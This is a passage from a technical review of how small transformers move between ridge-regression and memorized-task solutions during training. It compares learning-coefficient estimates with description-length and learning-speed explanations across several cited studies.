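During stages 3 and 4, many of the network's weights shrink to nearly zero. The clearest case is the final layer normalization, which rescales each of the 64 numbers in the network's internal state before the network computes its prediction from them. Most of its scaling weights shrink to nearly zero, so the prediction then depends on only a handful of the 64 numbers. In stage 4, the same thing happens in earlier normalization layers, especially the one before the first attention block.

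Related changes begin near the end of stage 2. The network initially encodes the four input coordinates and the label in five separate directions. One of these directions shrinks to 2.9 percent of the variation in the internal state right after this encoding, while each of the others accounts for about 24 percent. Several attention heads also begin to read from the same positions in every sequence, such as the previous label.

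Training used neither weight decay nor dropout, two common methods that discourage complex solutions. The collapse must therefore come from the optimizer, the architecture or the data.

A simplified example shows how a collapse can lower the coefficient. Suppose a network combines 64 independent inputs using 64 weights and multiplies the result by another weight u. If u is not zero, the data determine the product of u and each of the 64 weights, and these products contribute 64/2 = 32 to the coefficient. If u is zero, the 64 weights can vary freely and only u is fixed, so the contribution is 1/2.

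The exact coefficient doesn't depend on how steep the loss is, so it drops only when u reaches zero. At u = 0.1, the contribution is still 32. The estimate, however, does depend on steepness. If the inputs have variance 1, each of the 64 weights has curvature 2u². With u held fixed, the formula for a quadratic bowl and Hoogland and colleagues' settings give a total estimate of about 29 at u = 1 and only 3 at u = 0.1.

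Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their argument requires a complete collapse, and that they don't know whether collapse accounts for the whole fall. They do show that the estimate differs from two common measures of curvature, the sum of the curvatures and the largest curvature. Both measures began to fall at about step 20,000, while the estimate was still rising, and began to rise again at about step 120,000, shortly before the estimate's largest fall. However, both measures depend mostly on the steepest directions, and the effect calculated above occurs in shallow directions.

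Repeating the estimates with a weaker pull or a larger nβ would help distinguish the two explanations. Either change would make the sampler more sensitive to shallow directions, so the fall should shrink if it came only from lower curvature. The chains would need to be long enough to explore those directions.

### The curves at each task diversity

Carroll and colleagues applied the same method to their 24 larger transformers. Except at very small M, the curves broadly resemble the one for unlimited tasks. They have an early plateau, which may correspond to context-free prediction. All the estimates fall late in training.

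For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, the estimated coefficient also spikes near the step of lowest loss on new tasks, when the network starts to move away from the ridge solution. The tradeoff between loss and complexity predicts a rise at this point. Carroll and colleagues interpret the spike as a move from a simple early version of the ridge solution to a more complex early version of the memorized-task solution.

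The spike supports this interpretation only if it is larger than the change in loss alone would produce. The memorized-task predictor's loss is lower than ridge's by at least 0.3 at M = 362, and the gap is larger when there are fewer tasks. Carroll and colleagues used nβ = 30, so if a network's loss fell by this much while the average sampled loss stayed constant, its estimate would rise by at least 9. Plotting the average sampled loss separately would show whether the weights also became more sensitive to noise.

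For larger intermediate M, the spikes are weaker or absent. The estimates still appear higher than those of the network with unlimited tasks, and they remain higher at the end. This fits a more complex final solution, but the estimates do not clearly jump when the network starts to leave ridge. The network leaves ridge near or during the late general fall in the estimates, so this larger fall, which has another cause, could hide a rise caused by memorization.

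Carroll and colleagues suggest preventing the collapse and measuring the curves again. One could try this by fixing the scaling weights of the normalization layers. If spikes then appeared at larger M, the collapse had probably been hiding them.

The curves also raise doubts about the comparison at the end of training. The solutions that compete when a network leaves ridge may be early versions with different coefficients from the final ones. If so, the end-of-training estimates describe networks that have changed since that point. Carroll and colleagues consider this possibility but have no direct way to find the early solutions and measure their coefficients.

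### Transitions that lower the coefficient

In Hoogland and colleagues' run, the estimated learning coefficient rises over the first two stages. Stages 3 and 4 together reverse about a third of that rise while the loss continues to fall. Training therefore moves from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones only in the first two stages. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) similarly notes that stages in simple language models typically, but not always, raise the estimate.

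Saddle-to-saddle dynamics and the usual posterior transition do not explain these decreases in the learning coefficient, because in both, complexity increases as the loss falls. If two solutions have equal loss, the posterior should favor the simpler one from the start, so no transition between them should occur.

Carroll and colleagues reply that the lower-order terms can produce one. Suppose two solutions have equal loss, and the more complex one has a coefficient higher by Δλ but a constant lower by Δc. The complex solution holds more posterior mass until

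log n = Δc / Δλ,

and the simpler one holds more after that. With Δλ = 2 and Δc = 10, the switch comes at n of about 150.

This explanation works best for small differences in the coefficient. For the estimated fall of 44 in stage 4, a switch at n = 10,000 would require a constant difference of about 400 at equal loss. The loss also falls by 0.05 in that stage, which adds another 500 to the required difference. A standard normal prior wouldn't help, because it gives the collapsed scaling weights a higher density than the original ones. More plausibly, gradient training first finds an accurate solution and then simplifies it, even though a Bayesian learner would have preferred the simpler one throughout. Hoogland and colleagues also suggest that such a transition may arise from differences between gradient training and Bayesian inference.

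Grokking is the best-known example of a transition to a simpler solution. A network first memorizes its training examples, reaching a very low training loss, and only much later begins to predict unseen examples correctly. The memorizing and generalizing solutions have nearly equal training loss, so the coefficient could determine which one the posterior favors. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) describes an account of grokking that ranks the two solutions by their learning coefficients.

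The lower-order terms could explain why the posterior favors memorization at one dataset size and generalization at another, but not why a network trained on one dataset memorizes first and generalizes thousands of steps later. Grokking experiments usually reuse a fixed set of training examples, so the posterior doesn't change during the run.

Another measure of complexity rises and falls in a similar way. *Less is More* (2025) estimates the local dimension of a network's internal representations, roughly the number of directions in which they vary around a given point. In networks learning modular addition, this dimension rose during the first few thousand steps, then dropped significantly in the runs that grokked. It is measured from the network's activity rather than the volume of nearby weights, so its drop doesn't show that the learning coefficient fell too.

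Estimating the coefficient during grokking raises the same problems as in regression. For a small network learning addition modulo 53, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) saves 100 checkpoints and uses nβ = 2 with γ = 5. At these settings, a direction of curvature 1 contributes only 0.14 to the estimate instead of 0.5. A fall in the estimate across checkpoints could therefore equally come from a flatter loss or a lower coefficient.

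## Other explanations of the switch from ridge to memorized tasks

At intermediate task diversity, transformers first approach ridge and later memorize their tasks. The learning coefficient account predicts this order, but so does any account in which a network reaches a simpler solution first, however one defines "simpler", or in which ridge is merely faster to learn. Only results that these other accounts predict incorrectly can be evidence for the learning coefficient in particular.

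### Complexity as description length

The closest alternative is the one that Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues propose in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. It also trades loss against complexity, but it measures complexity by description length, the number of bits it takes to write a predictor down. The researchers treat training as a Bayesian choice between two predictors, which for regression are ridge and the memorized-task predictor. After N training steps, the log odds in favor of the memorized tasks are

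γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − log 2 · (K_mem^β − K_ridge^β).

Here ΔL is the difference between ridge's loss and the memorized-task predictor's loss on the training distribution, and K_mem and K_ridge are the two description lengths. The researchers fit α, β and γ to the network's behavior. (β and γ have nothing to do with the sampler settings of the same names.)

The ideal description length of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that computes it, but no algorithm can find that program in general. Wurgaft and colleagues approximate this length by compressing the predictor's Python code together with any data it needs, such as the list of tasks. They try four standard compression programs and keep the smallest result.

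The factor N^(1−α) reflects the assumption that a network learns less from each step as training goes on. If α were 0.5, 100 times as much training would count as only 10 times as much evidence.

The formula's log odds give a probability p for the memorized tasks, and the network's predicted output is p times the memorized-task prediction plus (1 − p) times the ridge prediction. Under a posterior over weights, by contrast, each sampled network is close to one solution or the other, and only the average over samples blends the two predictions.

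### How well the formula fits

For regression, Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on 4 to 4,096 tasks for 100,000 steps, and repeated this for several task dimensions, context lengths and network widths. Each combination of these last three settings has 11 training runs, and one set of three parameters has to describe all 11 throughout training. The researchers fitted these parameters on 80 percent of the combinations of task number and training time and held back the rest.

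On average, the formula explained 97 percent of the variance in the regression networks' predictions. The probability p had a correlation of 0.99 with the networks' measured position between the two predictors. Results for classification and for draws from urns were similarly good. But the held-back points lie on the same grid as the fitted ones, so this mostly tests interpolation. The paper describes how the parameters vary but gives no fitted values, so readers can't use them to predict when another network will switch.

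The formula also doesn't explain how a network learns ridge. At N = 0 only the complexity term remains, so an untrained network would already use the simpler predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply the formula only once the network's outputs resemble a mixture of the two predictors.

Removing any of the three parameters made the fit worse. Without α, the formula predicted that memorization would happen much too quickly. The free energy formula has the same problem when n is the number of training sequences. With 128 tasks, it predicts the switch about 900 times too early.

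Suppose the same correction applies here, so that the effective sample size is N^(1−α), where N is now the number of training sequences. If we keep the earlier assumptions of a coefficient of 4 per task and a loss gap of 0.3, an α of about 0.41 puts the predicted switch for 128 tasks at step 14,700, when the network began to leave ridge. The same α moves the predicted switch for 362 tasks from step 51 to about step 100,000. The error is far smaller, but the prediction is still too early, because this network stayed near ridge for all 150,000 steps.

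Networks above the task diversity threshold may also switch to memorized tasks if trained long enough. Raventós and colleagues concluded that more training brings these networks closer to ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance to both predictors and found that, with 256 and 512 regression tasks, networks approached both but approached the memorized-task predictor faster. They expect these networks to switch after very long training. The threshold would then reflect limited training time rather than limited capacity, but their runs ended before any such switch.

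### Description length compared with the learning coefficient

In regression, the two measures of complexity are almost proportional. A list of M eight-dimensional tasks contains 8M random numbers, which barely compress, so its description length grows about linearly with M. The learning coefficient is roughly half the number of stored values, or 4M. The formula raises the description length to a fitted power, so its good fit mainly shows that the complexity penalty grows as some power of the number of tasks. A formula based on the learning coefficient might fit equally well, but no published study appears to have tried one on the same networks.

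The two penalties depend differently on the amount of data. At 32 bits per number, a task takes 256 bits, which contributes 256 · log 2, or 177, to the log odds at every stage of training (before applying the power β). A learning coefficient of 4 contributes 4 · log n, which is 39 at n = 17,000 and 75 at n = 153.6 million. The learning coefficient's penalty grows because more data makes it worthwhile to store each number more precisely. It grows slowly, and an adjustable α could easily hide the growth.

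Description length also doesn't depend on the network that carries out the calculation. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks with wider feed-forward layers memorize more, and their fitted β falls exponentially with the width. But β is a free parameter, so the formula can fit this effect but doesn't predict it. The learning coefficient does depend on the network, so it could in principle predict the effect. For that, the gap between the coefficients of the memorized-task solution and ridge would have to shrink as networks get wider. Carroll and colleagues estimated coefficients for four network sizes, but they used them to show that the sizes behave alike and didn't test this prediction.

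In three classification settings with 16-dimensional items, the compressed code for the two predictors was about the same size when there were few items to memorize, but the transformers strongly preferred memorizing. To get a good fit, Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the code size of the generalizing predictor by five, and the formula still gave memorization too little weight in some cases. They suggest replacing description length with a measure that depends on the architecture, and cite the learning coefficient as a candidate.

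### Competition between learning speeds

A network may also reach the general solution first because it learns that solution faster. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) develops this idea for classification. Each sequence contains 100 items with labels of +1 or −1, followed by one of the same items without its label. The network can copy the label from the context, which works for new items, or recall it from memory. The training data contain a fixed set of labeled items, and the number of items in this set corresponds to task diversity.

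Nguyen and Reddy's network has one attention layer followed by a feed-forward part. It learned to copy when there were far more than about 10,000 items, but when there were far fewer it memorized the labels and never learned to copy. They explain this with a simplified model in which attention copies, the feed-forward part memorizes, and the network adds the two outputs.

The attention and feed-forward parts compete because gradient training responds to the remaining error. As the feed-forward part memorizes labels, less error is left to train the attention. If memorization finishes first, the network never learns to copy. In the simplified model, the time to learn copying is proportional to the context length. It also falls exponentially with b, the initial strength with which attention favors matching items, so raising b by 1 makes learning about 2.7 times as fast.

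Nguyen and Reddy measured how long memorization takes by training the feed-forward part alone on 500 to 50,000 items. It could memorize every set, so capacity was not the limit, and the time grew as the number of items to the power 0.7. Setting the two times equal gives a threshold proportional to the context length to the power 1/0.7, or 1.43. In the original transformer, the measured power was 1.41.

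Two of Nguyen and Reddy's experiments are hard to explain by complexity. In one, they trained about 250 networks near the threshold with different random seeds. Some learned to copy fairly early and others never did, with few in between. A posterior near its critical sample size would also give a mixture of solutions, but that mixture wouldn't depend on the starting weights, which determine the learning time in their model.

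In the other experiment, every context contained exactly 50 labels of each kind. Copying still gives the right answer, so this change should barely affect the loss or complexity of either solution. But in random contexts, the correct label is slightly more likely to be the more common one, which pushes the attention toward copying early in training. Balancing the labels removed this correlation, and far fewer networks learned to copy. The threshold also rose greatly.

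The threshold also seems too high for a Bayesian learner. Copying requires little more than setting two strengths in the simplified model, while memorization has to store thousands of random labels. Both bring the training loss close to zero, so the posterior should favor copying even with far fewer than 10,000 items, but the trained networks memorized instead. Nobody appears to have measured the learning coefficients of these two solutions, so this argument relies on a rough count.

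### Why networks later abandon the general solution

In Nguyen and Reddy's classification task, networks that had learned to copy stopped copying only when weight decay was applied more strongly to the attention than to the feed-forward part. Once a network copies well, little error remains, so memorization becomes very slow. Decay keeps weakening the attention, and as the feed-forward part gradually memorizes the labels, less error remains to drive the training that sustains copying.

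This explanation doesn't apply to regression, where Carroll and colleagues saw networks switch away from ridge without any weight decay. The difference is probably that copying already brings the classification loss near zero, whereas ridge leaves a loss that the memorized tasks can reduce. In Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments, weight decay even lowered the task diversity threshold, which favored ridge. Learning speed may still explain why ridge comes first in regression, but the loss gap is also needed to explain the later switch.

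*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains the switch in classification by accuracy alone. As Carroll and colleagues summarize it, a network predicts rare classes better from the context because it has seen too few examples to learn them. With more examples of a class, the memorized answer becomes more accurate than the in-context one, partly because the in-context mechanism has limited accuracy. The switch should therefore depend on the number of examples per class.

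Carroll and colleagues' regression runs partly fit this idea, since the networks with 16 to 256 tasks began to move away from ridge after a similar number of sequences per task. But a learning coefficient of 4 per task also predicts that this number would be nearly constant. Neither idea explains why the network with 362 tasks stayed near ridge after far more sequences per task.

The strategies may also help each other. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) models in-context learning and the slower strategy that eventually replaces it as both competing and cooperating. In the paper's classification task, the in-context strategy persisted when the example in the context exactly matched the one in the question. In the paper's model, this happens because the slower strategy loses its long-run advantage. The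 free energy formula would give the same result if exact matches removed the difference in loss between the strategies and copying had the lower learning coefficient, but it has no term for cooperation. Blocking one strategy during training and checking whether the other still develops would test whether they cooperate.

### More than two solutions, or only one

Results from Markov chains suggest that two solutions may not always be enough to describe a network. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) identified four predictors in transformers trained on a finite set of chains. Each predictor either recalls the training chains or infers a new one, using the frequencies of either single states or transitions. The researchers described each network as a weighted mixture of the four.

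They fitted the weights separately for every number of chains and every training time. Wurgaft and colleagues note that a similar approach would need more than 900 parameters for many of their own experiments, and that it can't predict conditions outside the fit. The mixture therefore describes the competition but doesn't predict which predictor should win. The free energy formula does predict this, but testing it would require the loss and learning coefficient of all four predictors.

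Gibson and colleagues found a lower threshold for Markov chains that is set by a race between memorization and the general mechanism. The outcome depends mainly on the speed of memorization, which slows as the number of chains grows, while the general mechanism takes about the same time to form regardless of that number. They suggest that some experiments look like a race and others like a capacity limit because there are two thresholds, one set by speed and one by capacity.

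Other models can pass through a temporary general stage without having a separate general solution. Turnbull and Simon model the training dynamics with kernel ridge regression, which learns weights for a fixed set of features. Its loss has a single basin, and gradient training fits the strongest patterns in the data first. A ridge-like stage in such a model would be a point on the training path, not a minimum with its own learning coefficient.

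Rising loss on new data isn't enough to identify a switch either. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) trains a small model on a fixed set of prompts using noisy gradient steps. The training loss always falls, but the test loss rises over training when there are few prompts and falls steadily when there are many. The rise could be ordinary overfitting within one solution. In regression, the evidence for a switch is stronger because researchers compared the networks' predictions with two known formulas.

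### Switching time and the number of tasks

The accounts also differ in how quickly the switching time should grow with the number of tasks. With a coefficient of 4 per task and a constant loss gap, the free energy formula predicts growth slightly faster than proportional, at about the number of tasks to the power 1.1. Wurgaft and colleagues predict growth clearly faster than proportional. Their measured times for draws from urns mostly followed this prediction, but the networks trained on 256 and 512 urns, for 2 million and 10 million steps, memorized more slowly than predicted. Nguyen and Reddy's memorization time grows more slowly than proportionally, as the number of tasks to the power 0.7.

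The regression results don't settle the matter. Raventós and colleagues found a power of 0.47 for their smaller transformer. Carroll and colleagues' step counts give an average power of about 0.9 between 16 and 256 tasks. But their learning rate was still rising, so the total amount of learning grew as the square of the step number. Measured by total learning, the power is about 1.8, so the same runs can support either slower or faster than proportional growth.

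These numbers also describe different events. The regression studies recorded the step at which a network was closest to ridge or predicted new tasks best. Wurgaft and colleagues recorded the later step at which the network was equally close to both predictors. A fair comparison would use the same definition of the switch and a constant learning rate.

### Tests with the data held fixed

Varying the number of tasks changes the loss gap, complexity and learning speed together. Changing the training procedure while keeping the data fixed separates these three factors better.

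| What changes | Learning coefficient | Description length | Learning speed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | no effect on the posterior | no effect | can decide the outcome near the threshold | both outcomes across seeds in classification |
| Learning rate | no effect on the posterior | only through refitted α and γ | matters if it changes the relative speeds | a falling rate sometimes led to fuller memorization |
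| Network width | through the coefficients and the losses the network can reach | through a refitted β | through the speed of each part | wider networks memorized more |
| Weight decay | through the prior | through refitted parameters | can make copying fade | needed for fading in classification, not in regression |

The learning rate results are hard to explain with either complexity account. At a constant rate, some of Wurgaft and colleagues' networks stopped partway to the memorized-task predictor, although the formula predicts that they should reach it. Lowering the rate during training removed this early stop in some urn and regression runs. In regression, this worked after a 500-step warmup but not after a 5,000-step one, even though the loss gap and the complexity of the ideal predictors were the same in both cases.

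Nguyen and Reddy's model suggests a sharper test, which is to double the learning rate for the attention alone. This would halve the time needed to learn copying, and by their scaling law the threshold should then fall to about 37 percent of its original value. The posterior would not change. Raising the learning rate of the whole network, by contrast, speeds up both parts equally and should leave the threshold where it is. Their published tests don't include the attention-only experiment.

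A similar experiment in regression could use the network with 128 tasks, which clearly leaves ridge. It would train many copies on the same data with different starting weights and different learning rates for each layer, then compare when they switch. If the switching times varied widely while the losses and estimated coefficients of the two solutions stayed the same, the learning coefficient could not determine when the network switches. It might still help determine which solutions the network visits.
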